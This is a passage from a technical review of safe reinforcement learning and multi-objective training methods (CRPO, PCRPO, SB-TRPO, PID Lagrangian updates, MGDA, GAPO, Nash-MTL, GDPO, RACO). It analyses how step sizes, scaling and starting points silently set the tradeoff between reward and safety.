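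CRPO does not use a Lagrange multiplier, but its ratio of safety steps to reward steps still depends on the constraint's multiplier. With step size s, a reward step lowers x by 2sx and a safety step raises it by 2s(1 − x). Near x = 0.776, these changes are about 1.55s and 0.45s, so CRPO has to take about 3.5 safety steps per reward step to stay there, which equals the multiplier. If the safety step size were five times the reward step size, about 0.7 safety steps per reward step would be enough. Calculating the multiplier from a training log therefore requires the step sizes as well as the step counts.

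The step size also affects how far the system goes past the limit. From the switching point, one reward step with s = 0.01 raises the risk from 0.05 to about 0.057. With s = 0.1, one step raises it to 0.14, and the system then needs several safety steps to recover. The system keeps returning to the same switching point in both cases, but with the larger step size it is well above the limit for much more of its training.

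### The claim of less tuning

Xu and colleagues argue that CRPO is easier to tune because it has no multiplier that needs a starting value and a learning rate. They compared it with a multiplier method on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole) and swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), each with two costs. The multiplier method needed a search over learning rates, and the best rate for Cartpole was ten times the best rate for Acrobot. CRPO used η = 0.5 for both. CRPO's costs fell below the limits sooner and then stayed almost exactly at them. The multiplier method enforced the limits sometimes too strictly and sometimes too loosely, and it earned less reward.

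They attribute this to CRPO's "immediate switches". CRPO stops reducing a cost as soon as the cost is acceptable, whereas a multiplier takes time to fall. Their theory also favours CRPO. For neural network policies, halving the guaranteed bound on violation takes about 4 times as many rounds with CRPO and 16 times as many with an earlier multiplier method, ignoring an error that depends on the size of the network.

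In a robustness test on Acrobot, CRPO's learning curves were almost the same with the tolerance η set to 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10. This is good evidence that η needs little tuning on that task. But an Acrobot episode lasts 500 steps, and each step adds at most 1 to each cost, so a tolerance of 10 is only 2% of the largest possible total. On a task with a limit of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.5 would double the permitted cost.

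### Steps that serve both objectives

In *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024) object that CRPO can go back and forth near a limit, with reward steps and cost steps undoing each other. Their method, PCRPO, puts a band around the limit. It works only on reducing cost when cost is above the band, works only on increasing reward when cost is below it, and combines the two in each step when cost is inside it.

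To combine reward and safety, the algorithm finds the direction that raises reward fastest and the direction that lowers cost fastest. If the angle between them is 90° or less, it averages them. If the angle is larger, it first removes from each direction the part that points against the other, an operation called projection. Suppose the reward direction is (2, 0) and the safety direction is (−1, 1). Projection turns the first into (1, 1), which for a small step raises reward without affecting cost, and the second into (0, 1), which lowers cost without affecting reward. A small step along their average, (0.5, 1), raises reward and lowers cost.

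After projection, the weight on each direction controls the progress of one objective. For example, doubling the weight on (1, 1) doubles the gain in reward without changing the reduction in cost. These mixing weights are therefore ordinary tradeoff parameters. Gu and colleagues set them to 0.5 in their analysis "for the purpose of simplification", and their algorithm's update formulas use the same value.

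The band's settings also have to be chosen. For a walking robot, the cost limit was 40 and the band extended 5 units either side. For a humanoid learning to stand up, the limit was 1,200 and the band extended 300 either side. For a four-legged robot, the limit was 0.5 and the band extended 0.25 either side, which is four times as wide relative to the limit as the walking robot's band. In a test on the walking robot, the cost settled at the boundary of the band when the band was fixed at 20 either side, and at the limit when the band narrowed during training. In one configuration, Gu and colleagues also allowed combined steps to change the policy five times as much as reward steps, by a standard measure of the difference between policies.

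In the caution example, the band and the starting point determine the final tradeoff. There is only one setting to adjust, so the reward and safety directions are exactly opposite. Projection removes both, and training stops as soon as the system enters the band. If the band runs from a risk of 0.03 to 0.05, a system that starts out reckless stops near 0.05, where the implied tradeoff parameter is about 3.5, while one that starts out overcautious stops near 0.03, where it is about 4.8. In a large network the directions are rarely exact opposites, but the combined step shrinks as they get closer to it.

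PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO at a lower safety cost on the walking and standing tasks. On a hopping task from another benchmark, it earned more reward than three other methods and stayed within the safety limit, which two of them struggled to do. In the walking and standing comparisons, however, Gu and colleagues let violations influence training only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration.

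### Requiring a share of the possible improvement

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, set the cost limit to zero for hazards such as a robot colliding with a person, because they consider no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. They argue that when violations are frequent, CRPO and PCRPO work almost exclusively on reducing cost and perform the task badly. This seems plausible, since a switching rule with a limit of zero and a small tolerance would rarely take a reward step. However, they found no public code for either method and didn't test them.

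SB-TRPO limits how much the policy can change in one step. Within that limit, the algorithm calculates the largest possible cut in cost and requires the step to achieve a fixed share of it, called the safety bias. The rest of the step can go towards reward. Suppose a pure reward step would raise cost by 2 and a pure safety step would lower it by 4. With a safety bias of 0.75, the step has to lower cost by 3. A mixture that puts weight m on the safety step changes cost by 2(1 − m) − 4m, which equals −3 when m = 5/6. If the reward step raised cost by 4 instead, m would have to be 7/8. The algorithm therefore recalculates m at every step, but a person sets the safety bias.

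Wagner and colleagues used a safety bias of 0.75 on every task and also tried values from 0.6 to 0.9. They prove that, for problems with finitely many situations and actions, and assuming ideal steps, any value strictly between 0 and 1 eventually leads to the lowest possible cost and the best reward available at that cost. In their experiments, however, raising the safety bias moved the trained policies along an almost straight line from more reward to more safety. They take this as a sign that the method isn't overly sensitive to the setting, but one would also expect this pattern from a tradeoff parameter.

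In one task, a simple robot must reach a series of goals among hazards. SB-TRPO avoided violations in 68% of episodes and had an average reward of 1.6, counting episodes with a violation as zero. CPO, an older method that corresponds to a safety bias of 1, avoided violations in 86% of episodes, but its average reward was −1.3. A third method, FOCOPS, had a reward of 2.2 but avoided violations in only 34% of episodes.

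Wagner and colleagues report that SB-TRPO had either the best reward or the best safety on every task. They compare rewards only among methods that avoid violations in at least half of episodes, and safety only among methods with a positive reward. On this task, these cutoffs exclude FOCOPS from the reward comparison and CPO from the safety comparison. Requiring methods to avoid violations in at least 80% of episodes would have excluded SB-TRPO from the reward comparison too. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method was close to perfectly safe on the harder tasks, and recommend additional safeguards when a policy is in use.

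### How fast a multiplier responds

Two update rules can lead to the same policy but cause very different amounts of violation during training. Suppose the cost starts 40 units above its limit and each update removes a fixed fraction of the remaining excess. If the fraction is one-half, the excess before each update adds up to 80 over training. If it is one-tenth, the total is 400. Both versions end at the limit, so comparing only the final policies would miss this difference.

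The plain Lagrangian update changes the multiplier by K × (cost − limit) after each round, where K is a learning rate that a person sets. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it tends to react late. It rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is highest just as the cost gets back to the limit. The high penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier falls, and the cost rises past the limit again.

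Stooke and colleagues took their solution from PID control, a standard way to regulate machinery. They added two terms to the running total. One is proportional to the current excess, so it disappears as soon as the cost is back at the limit. The other is proportional to the latest increase in cost, so it can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit. It ignores decreases in cost, which biases the rule towards safety. A person has to set the strength of all three terms, and they did so by hand.

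The experiments measured the total excess over training as well as the final reward. With the plain update, a higher K reduced the total excess, but very high values also reduced the final reward because the multiplier swung between extremes. K therefore acted as a tradeoff parameter between violations during training and reward at the end. Adding the proportional term allowed combinations of high reward and low total excess that the plain update couldn't reach. It also reduced the total excess on all four tasks over a wide range of K. This is an improvement however a developer weighs reward against violations, but the developer still has to choose among the better combinations.

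Stooke and colleagues also corrected for the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward in a task by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged, but the multiplier and the strengths of the three terms then have to be 10 times as large. Their correction rescales the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so a multiplier of 1 always means that reward and cost contribute equally to the update. When they scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, training was almost identical across the three scales with the correction and very different without it.

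The correction makes the method's settings easier to reuse, but it also obscures the rate at which the method trades reward for safety. In the caution example, the gradients have lengths 2x and 2(1 − x), so their ratio is x/(1 − x), which equals this rate. The corrected multiplier is therefore 1 wherever the two pressures balance, whether the limit is 0.25 or 0.04. To recover the rate, the corrected multiplier has to be multiplied by the ratio, which is 1 when the limit is 0.25 and 4 when it is 0.04.

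### Two newer multiplier rules

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control, a more general technique that includes the plain and PID updates as special cases. It estimates how noise and changes in the policy are affecting the cost, and corrects the multiplier for them. They also replace the fixed limit during training with a target that starts at the current cost and gradually tightens to the limit. They call the early part of this path "a controlled violation margin".

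A person sets how fast the target tightens. If the cost is initially steady, then after 20 units of time the target still allows 74% of the initial excess at a speed of 0.05, but only 4% at a speed of 0.25. Although a slower target allows more excess early in training, it can lead to fewer violations overall. In a test with a simulated race car and the training algorithm PPO, the cost was over the limit 34% of the time at the slower speed and 63% at the faster one. With another algorithm, TRPO, the figures were 34% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues explain that demanding quick compliance makes the multiplier change abruptly, so the cost overshoots.

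Another setting controls how strongly the multiplier reacts to the gap between cost and target. In the same task with PPO, the violation rate was 70% when this setting was 1, 33% at the default of 0.1 and 20% at 0.01. All three were improvements on the plain update (84%) and PID (79%), which Zhang and colleagues present as evidence of robustness. But the setting still changes the violation rate more than threefold, and they don't report the reward for each setting in their main comparison. Across their experiments, they report reductions of up to 74% in the violation rate and 67% in the average cost, with competitive rewards.

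*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) removes the multiplier's learning rate. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm calculates a new multiplier from the ordinary average cost and a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high reward and low cost. The penalty begins when the sum of the two averages exceeds the cost limit, which can happen while the policy is still within that limit. If every episode had the same cost, the penalty would begin at half the limit.

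The method has a strength setting, which Yu and colleagues set to 0.1. If every episode has the same cost, the multiplier is the strength times (2 × cost − limit), up to a maximum. With a limit of 25, the multiplier is 2.5 when the cost equals the limit. If keeping the cost at the limit requires a larger multiplier, the cost will settle above the limit, and if a smaller one is enough, it will settle below. Yu and colleagues prove that the method reaches the exact optimum if the strength matches a value that depends on the optimal multiplier, which a developer doesn't know in advance. For other strengths, they prove a bound on how far the cost can exceed the limit. They tried strengths from 0.1 upwards on one task, and every final cost was below the limit, with similar rewards.

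Their results on two simulated robots, a four-legged one (Ant) and a two-legged one (Walker2d), show how little the final policy can reveal about training. The limit is 25 in both tasks:

| Task | Update rule | Final reward | Final cost | Share of training updates over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Plain | 3,206 | 22.5 | 38.7% |
| Ant | Structural dual | 3,200 | 19.7 | 6.7% |
| Walker2d | Plain | 2,982 | 13.5 | 41.7% |
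| Walker2d | Structural dual | 3,147 | 14.2 | 13.0% |

Yu and colleagues reran the plain method to record its violations during training, so its figures in the last column may come from different runs, but the differences are large. They also tested their own method on a benchmark of 18 settings with a first-person camera view. It was the only method whose average cost was within the budget in all 18, and in each it had the highest reward of the methods within budget.

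### Who is exposed during training

How much these violations matter depends on where training takes place. Wagner and colleagues assume a simulator or another controlled environment and don't study safety during training. Under that assumption, a robot can crash a thousand times while it learns without harming anyone, and a developer can reasonably choose K for the sake of the final policy alone. Stooke and colleagues consider settings where errors during training can cause wear on a robot or damage its surroundings, so they treat total excess as a result in its own right.

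The same setting can therefore be a purely technical choice in one project and a value judgment in another. Suppose a company trains a robot in a simulator with PCRPO's 640,000-step delay before safety affects training, then continues training it in a warehouse with the same code. If nobody removes the delay, the robot will spend its first 640,000 steps in the warehouse learning to earn reward, with no penalty for hitting workers.

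## Combining objectives without weights: the role of units and scaling

PCRPO averages its reward and safety directions, giving each a fixed share of one-half. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun applied to neural networks, computes new shares at every step. But these shares depend on the lengths of the gradients, which depend on the units of the objectives. A developer who counts harmful answers per thousand instead of per hundred can therefore change the tradeoff even though the harm is the same.

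### The shortest combination of gradients

MGDA combines the objectives' gradients using nonnegative weights that sum to 1, chosen to make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the combined gradient is not zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers every objective. It is zero only at a Pareto-stationary point.

The calculation is easy for two gradients at right angles. Let their lengths be L₁ and L₂, with weight a on the first and 1 − a on the second. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the combination is

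a²L₁² + (1 − a)²L₂².

Its slope with respect to a is zero when aL₁² = (1 − a)L₂², which gives a = L₂²/(L₁² + L₂²). The two sides of this equation are the rates at which the two objectives fall, so both improve equally fast. If L₁ = 1 and L₂ = 3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and each objective falls by 0.9 per unit of step size. Equal weights of 0.5 would give rates of 0.5 and 4.5.

Li and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, both objectives improve equally whatever the angle between their gradients, as long as both weights are strictly between 0 and 1. When the gradients point in similar directions, the shortest combination can be the shorter gradient alone, and the other objective may then improve faster.

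Whether two objectives improve "equally fast" depends on their units. If the developer records the second objective in numbers ten times as large, its gradient has length 30 and the weights become 900/901 and 1/901. Both objectives now improve at a rate of about 1 in their recorded units. In the original units, the second objective improves at a rate of about 0.1, a tenth as fast as the first, although the two rates were equal before the change.

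This can change the final system too. Let the caution example have a second setting, carelessness y, which makes both objectives worse, so that A = x² + y² and B = (1 − x)² + y². Training starts at x = 0.5 with y² = 0.5, so A and B are both 0.75. The shortest combination of the gradients has weight 1 − x on A, and it points straight along y. MGDA therefore removes the carelessness, leaves x at 0.5 and ends with a risk of 0.25. If the developer multiplies B by 10 and repeats the run in very small steps, training ends at x ≈ 0.20 with a risk of about 0.63 in the old units. The implied weight on lost helpfulness has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. An equally weighted sum would react in the opposite way: multiplying B by 10 would move x from 0.5 to 0.91 and cut the risk to less than 0.01. (MGDA's result also depends on the starting value of x.)

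Li and colleagues point out that MGDA's direction mostly follows the objective with the smallest gradient, which may be one that needs little further improvement. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, found a similar imbalance when they trained one model on three tasks using photographs of rooms. With MGDA, the model was slightly better at estimating the angles of surfaces than a model trained only for that task, with an average error of 24.88° against 25.01°. It was worse than the corresponding single-task model at labelling objects, scoring 30.47 against 38.30 on a standard overlap measure.

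Users of MGDA often rescale the gradients first. According to *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022), Sener and Koltun's own code does so, using the length of each gradient and the current value of its objective. The proof that MGDA reaches a Pareto-stationary point still holds after rescaling, so it gives no reason to prefer one scale to another, even though the scale affects which of these points training reaches.

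### Dividing by the length of the gradient

Li and colleagues' gradient-adaptive policy optimization (GAPO) divides each objective's gradient (helpfulness and harmlessness) by its length raised to the power p, then applies MGDA. MGDA equalizes progress on the rescaled objectives, so progress on each original objective is proportional to its gradient's length raised to the power p.

Multiplying an objective by 10 makes its gradient 10 times as long, which multiplies its relative progress by 10 to the power p in the new units. Converting back to the old units divides by 10. The two effects cancel only when p = 1. For gradient lengths of 1 and 3, the ratios are:

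| Power p | Progress on first and second objective | The same after multiplying the second objective by 10, in its old units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain MGDA) | 1 : 1 | 1 : 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 : 3 | 1 : 3 |
| 2 | 1 : 9 | 1 : 90 |

When p = 2 and the gradients are perpendicular, GAPO moves in the same direction as an equally weighted sum of the original objectives, the kind of method it was meant to improve on. When p = 1 and there are two objectives, both rescaled gradients have length 1. The shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length is their midpoint, so GAPO gives each rescaled gradient a weight of 0.5 at every step. P-GAPO, the variant that takes weights from the user, makes the same update when the user enters 0.5 and 0.5.

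Unequal weights in P-GAPO control the direction of training but, unlike weights in an ordinary sum, don't determine a final balance. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the combination of the rescaled gradients has a length of at least 0.2, so the update can't shrink to zero at a compromise. In the original caution example, which has a single setting x, a weight of 0.6 on lost helpfulness would push x all the way to 0, whereas the ordinary weighted sum stops at x = 0.4. In experiments, P-GAPO gave better compromises than a weighted sum of rewards when the weight on helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, and slightly worse results at 0.2 and 0.8.

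Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open language model, with each method. They scored the results on two sets of test prompts, using the same reward and cost models as in training. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Helpfulness, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | Share of answers harmless | Helpfulness, HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | Share of answers harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% | 5.75 | 5.25 | 75.17% |
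| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% | 9.44 | −5.02 | 51.25% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% | −2.53 | 13.07 | 99.83% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% | 7.62 | 5.70 | 75.82% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% | 10.90 | 8.22 | 84.00% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% | 12.56 | 9.82 | 89.49% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% | 12.87 | 9.58 | 88.88% |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on every measure, so rescaling helped here regardless of how one weighs the two goals. Safe RLHF hardly changed harmlessness. Li and colleagues suspect that the model was already close to the cost limit, so the multiplier fell quickly and training then put little weight on reducing harm.

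Choosing between p = 1 and p = 2 requires deciding how much helpfulness matters relative to harmlessness. On the first set of prompts, p = 2 scores 0.19 points higher than p = 1 on helpfulness and 1.11 lower on harmlessness, so it is better only for someone who puts more than about 85% of the weight on helpfulness. On the second set, it scores 0.31 higher on helpfulness and 0.24 lower on harmlessness, so the break-even weight is about 44%. Li and colleagues rank the methods by the plain average of the two scores, which favours p = 1 on the first set and narrowly favours p = 2 on the second. When they used GPT-4o as the judge instead, p = 1 did much better than p = 2.

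To save memory, they computed gradients only for the model's last layer. The guarantee that a small step improves both objectives therefore applies to changes in that layer, but not necessarily to changes in the whole network.

### Bargaining over each step

Navon and colleagues reach a similar rule from game theory. They treat each task as a player in a negotiation over the next update, and the player's payoff is the progress the update makes on that task. If the players can't agree, the parameters stay as they are. John Nash showed in 1953 that only one solution to such a problem satisfies four conditions:

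- no other agreement is better for one player and at least as good for the rest;
- swapping the players' labels makes no difference;
- adding options that nobody ends up choosing makes no difference;
- changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoff makes no difference.

The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' gains over their fallback, called the disagreement point. Multiplying one objective by 10 multiplies the product by 10 for every possible update, so the best update stays the same. Navon and colleagues describe this invariance to scaling as the only one of the four conditions that isn't natural for training a model on several tasks. They defend it because without it a single large gradient could dominate.

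Nash-MTL gives each gradient a weight equal to one divided by the progress on its task. With two tasks, this amounts to scaling both gradients to length 1 and adding them, so it moves in the same direction as GAPO with p = 1. With more tasks, it also gives more weight to a task when the other gradients work against it.

Indifference to units seems to matter a lot when tasks have very different scales. Navon and colleagues tested shared models on 11 properties of molecules and compared them with separate models for each property. The shared models' errors were on average 177.6% higher with a plain sum of the losses, 120.5% higher with MGDA and 62.0% higher with Nash-MTL. Adding the logarithms of the losses, a much simpler way to ignore units, lowered the figure to 77.8%, which is most of Nash-MTL's improvement over the plain sum.

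The bargaining solution still contains priorities. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) describes a general version that gives each player's gain an explicit weight. Nash-MTL is the special case with equal weights. For perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, equal weights produce progress in the ratio 1 to 3, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 produce a ratio of 1 to 1.5.

Because the bargain treats the players equally, its result also depends on which objectives are listed. If a developer has one objective for helpfulness and two nearly identical ones for harmlessness, harmlessness gets about two-thirds of the weight. A plain sum has the same problem. MGDA doesn't, because listing a gradient twice leaves the shortest combination of gradients unchanged. However, MGDA's result depends on the units of the objectives.

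The result also depends on the disagreement point, or fallback. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players can strengthen their position by improving their fallback. If the bargaining were over the final caution level instead of each step, a fallback of A = 1 and B = 1 would make the product of the gains largest at x = 0.5. If the fallback on lost helpfulness improved to A = 0.5, perhaps because an existing product is already fairly helpful, the best x would drop to about 0.37 and the risk would rise from 0.25 to about 0.39. Nash-MTL uses the current parameters as the fallback at every step, which protects what each objective has already gained but doesn't compensate an objective that has done badly so far.

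### Rescaling rewards instead of gradients

Calculating a separate gradient for every objective takes a lot of computation. He et al. found that a gradient-based weighting method made each training step take about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long on small language models. Developers of language models therefore more often rescale the rewards, which adds almost no computation.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the usual starting point, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the answer. When there are several rewards, practitioners usually add them first and then rescale the sum.

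Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that this discards information. With two answers and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, so an answer that meets both requirements gets no more reinforcement than one that meets a single requirement. Their method, GDPO, rescales each reward separately and then adds the results, which gives −1.41 and 1.41 in the second case. It then rescales across the whole batch to keep the numbers stable.

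Liu and colleagues also describe a group of three answers in which two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so each total is 1. GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO doesn't distinguish the answers either, because the separately rescaled scores are exact opposites and cancel in the sum, although Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO keeps the difference. If the second reward has a weight of 0.99 instead of 1, GRPO rescales the small gap between the totals and favours the first two answers as strongly as it would with a weight of 0.25. In a group like this, GRPO's advantages depend only on which weight is larger, while GDPO's advantages before the final rescaling are proportional to the difference between the weights.

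GDPO divides each reward by its standard deviation within a group of answers. The choice of units therefore doesn't matter, since multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies its standard deviation by 10 too. But the division also sets how much each reward counts relative to the others. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, of which 8 are correct and 15 are short enough. The standard deviation is 0.5 for correctness and about 0.24 for length. After the division, being correct is worth 2 points and being short enough is worth about 4.1, so in this group being short enough counts about twice as much as being correct.

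SAW, the method of He and colleagues that sets weights from each reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, corrects this tendency. They argue that once a model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining variation is mostly noise, and GDPO inflates the noise to the same size as a useful signal. If the whole batch looks like the group above, the four combinations of these methods value a correct answer very differently, although the developer has expressed no priority in any of them:

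| Method | Value of being correct relative to being short enough |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 |
| GDPO | 0.5 |
| GRPO with SAW | 3.9 |
| GDPO with SAW | 1.9 |

These ratios change as the model learns. When 8 of the 16 answers are short enough and 8 are correct, all four methods give equal weight to shortness and correctness.

SAW's weights depend on where a reward's scale starts, though not on its units. If rewards can be negative, the method first shifts them so that the lowest possible score is about zero. If scores have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale that starts at 0, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.25. On a scale that starts at −3, the method adds 3 to every score and the ratio falls to about 0.05, even if no answer ever scores below 0. Against another reward with a ratio of 0.25, this reward's weight would drop from 0.5 to 0.17. He and colleagues acknowledge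 this sensitivity but report that it didn't change the order of the rewards in their experiments.

Rescaling can also disable a setting that appears to control safety. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses GDPO to train a system that recommends films and games while respecting each user's sensitivities, such as a phobia of needles. A factor in the reward formula "controls the overall penalty magnitude" for unsafe recommendations. But the algorithm then divides the safety reward by its standard deviation. A developer who doubled the factor to make the system safer would double both the reward and its standard deviation, leaving the result almost unchanged. The priority given to safety depends instead on a second set of weights, which the algorithm applies after rescaling.

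### When changing a weight changes little

Liu and colleagues tested whether weights do what developers expect. They trained the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The length reward was much easier to earn. When they trained a smaller model, both GRPO and GDPO maximized the length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

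Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of answers over the length limit shifted by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The weight a developer sets can therefore be a poor guide to the priority that training produces, especially when one objective is much easier than the other.

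Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect. Before training, the model solved 55.4% of the AIME problems and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers. After training, the results were:

| Length reward | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short answers that are also correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

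Under the new condition, brevity has no value in a wrong answer. This is a priority, which is easier to understand than a weight of 0.25. With the condition in place, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 also steadily relaxed the limit.

Adding an objective can lower performance on another. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the same model to write code that passes tests and stays within the length limit, then added a reward for code that runs without errors. Under GDPO, the added reward reduced the share of programs with errors on the Taco benchmark from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the pass rate also fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

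The evidence for rescaling each reward separately is mixed. GDPO beat GRPO in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. In their tool-calling task, a small model's average accuracy was 32.81% with GDPO and 30.18% with GRPO. Another variant, which drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, reached 29.26% but never produced the required format. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that GDPO can also do much worse than GRPO. They trained a language model to improve some properties of a candidate drug while preserving others. The model succeeded on 33.7% of molecules before training. When they averaged the properties, the success rate fell to 24.2% with GRPO and 9.5% with GDPO.

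Combining the properties with formulas that give priority to whichever one is doing worst reversed the losses. For GRPO, the formula was the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.3, so one bad property lowers the total more. Using it raised GRPO's success rate to 39.7%. Another formula that emphasizes the worst property raised GDPO's to 37.3%.

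Gao and colleagues then put the properties on a common scale, using a margin for each that counts as a meaningful change. The margin is 0.1 for drug-likeness, 0.2 for predicted heart risk and 1.0 for a measure related to fat solubility. This scaling raised the success rates further, to 48.9% and 47.0%. With these margins, a change of 0.1 in drug-likeness counts as much as a change of 0.2 in heart risk. A chemist could check and dispute the margins more easily than a standard deviation that changes with every batch.

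### How well plain sums do

If a plain sum of the losses performs as well as these methods, a developer has less reason to accept weights that she can't see. Kurin and colleagues compared several specialized methods, including MGDA, with an unweighted sum. The tests covered digit recognition, 40 attributes of faces, street scenes and up to 50 robot tasks. No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum. For 50 robot tasks, a run with the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three specialized methods, including MGDA, took more than a week.

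Their explanation is that earlier comparisons gave the plain sum too little protection against overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). They suggest that the specialized methods work partly by preventing overfitting, because they can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, including many where training on the plain sum would continue. Standard techniques, such as penalizing large parameters, can also prevent overfitting, with less computation. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, similarly concluded from large experiments on language and vision that the specialized methods achieved nothing that ordinary training could not.

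These results weaken the case for using MGDA and its relatives to improve performance, but they don't make the plain sum neutral. In the robot experiments, Kurin and colleagues first normalized the rewards, which is a choice of scale. In the street-scene experiments, the plain sum did well even though one loss was about ten times the other. But there they could choose a different saved version of the model for each measure, so no single model had to perform well on all of them. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how each method would balance the tasks in one finished model.

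Kurin and colleagues also didn't test Nash-MTL. In Navon and colleagues' experiments on ten robot tasks, Nash-MTL succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 49% for a basic shared model. Much of that gap may come from a weak baseline, because when Kurin and colleagues improved the training setup on the same benchmark, the plain sum matched the other methods they tested. They accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't examine, and that more tuning might help some of the other methods.

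### Keeping the user's weights

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* for specialized methods that keep an explicit weight. Like Li and colleagues, they object that MGDA ignores the user's preferences. In their method, RACO, the user enters a weight for each objective, and the algorithm starts each step from the weighted sum of the gradients. It then adds a correction that favours the objective making the least progress.

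The correction is a second combination of the gradients, and without a limit it could override the user's weights. If those weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the correction might use 0.3 and 0.7, which favours the objective the user cares about less. RACO caps each correction weight at the user's weight for that objective, so these become 0.3 and 0.2. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where training settles is also a stationary point of the user's weighted sum. The correction can affect the path training takes and, if there are several such points, which one it reaches, but the user's weights still describe the balance between the objectives there. MGDA and GAPO have no comparable guarantee.

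RACO was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, where the better of two summaries was the longer one in 60% of the training pairs. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, an ordinary weighted loss improved quality but reduced conciseness, while RACO improved both. The ordinary loss is RACO without its correction for conflicting gradients, so this is good evidence that the correction can help even when the weights are fixed. It also counts against the conclusion that plain sums are always enough.

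Besides the weights, RACO still has a setting c, the size of the correction. Chen and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.4 for two families of instruction-trained models, 0.7 for a third, and 0.8 for models without instruction training. On one task, a larger c made summaries slightly better but longer. In theory, c doesn't change the conditions that a final point has to meet, but in a training run of limited length it can shift the balance between objectives.

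Chen and colleagues also compared answers to potentially harmful requests, using GPT-5.1 as a judge. RACO won between 43% and 79% of comparisons, depending on the model, the weights and the rival method. Some of its weaker results came at high weights on harmlessness, where it gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. They had instructed the judge to put harmlessness first, so the win rates partly measure how closely each model's balance between harmlessness and helpfulness matches the judge's.

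## Where training starts and when it stops

RACO's guarantee describes the points where training can settle. A neural network usually has many such points, and developers often stop training before reaching any of them. The result therefore depends on the starting model and on when training stops. Neither choice appears in the objective weights, but either can substantially shift the balance between objectives.

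### Steps that improve every objective

MGDA moves only in directions that improve every objective, and stops when no such direction exists. Where it stops depends on where it starts, which can be seen by letting the caution level x go outside the range from 0 to 1. At x = 3, the lost helpfulness A = x² is 9 and the risk B = (1 − x)² is 4, and lowering x reduces both until x = 1, where the risk is zero and less caution would raise it. With a step size of 0.1, each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 1, so x is 2.6 after one step and about 1.02 after twenty.

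If training starts at x = −2, raising x improves both objectives until x = 0. If it starts at x = 0.3, a step in either direction makes one of them worse, so x stays at 0.3.

| Starting x | Where training leads | Lost helpfulness A | Risk B | Implied weight w on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.7 |

Three developers could run the same code in the same units and get these three systems. The developer whose system starts out far too cautious ends up with the most cautious system that anyone could defend, because MGDA reduces caution only as long as doing so improves both objectives.

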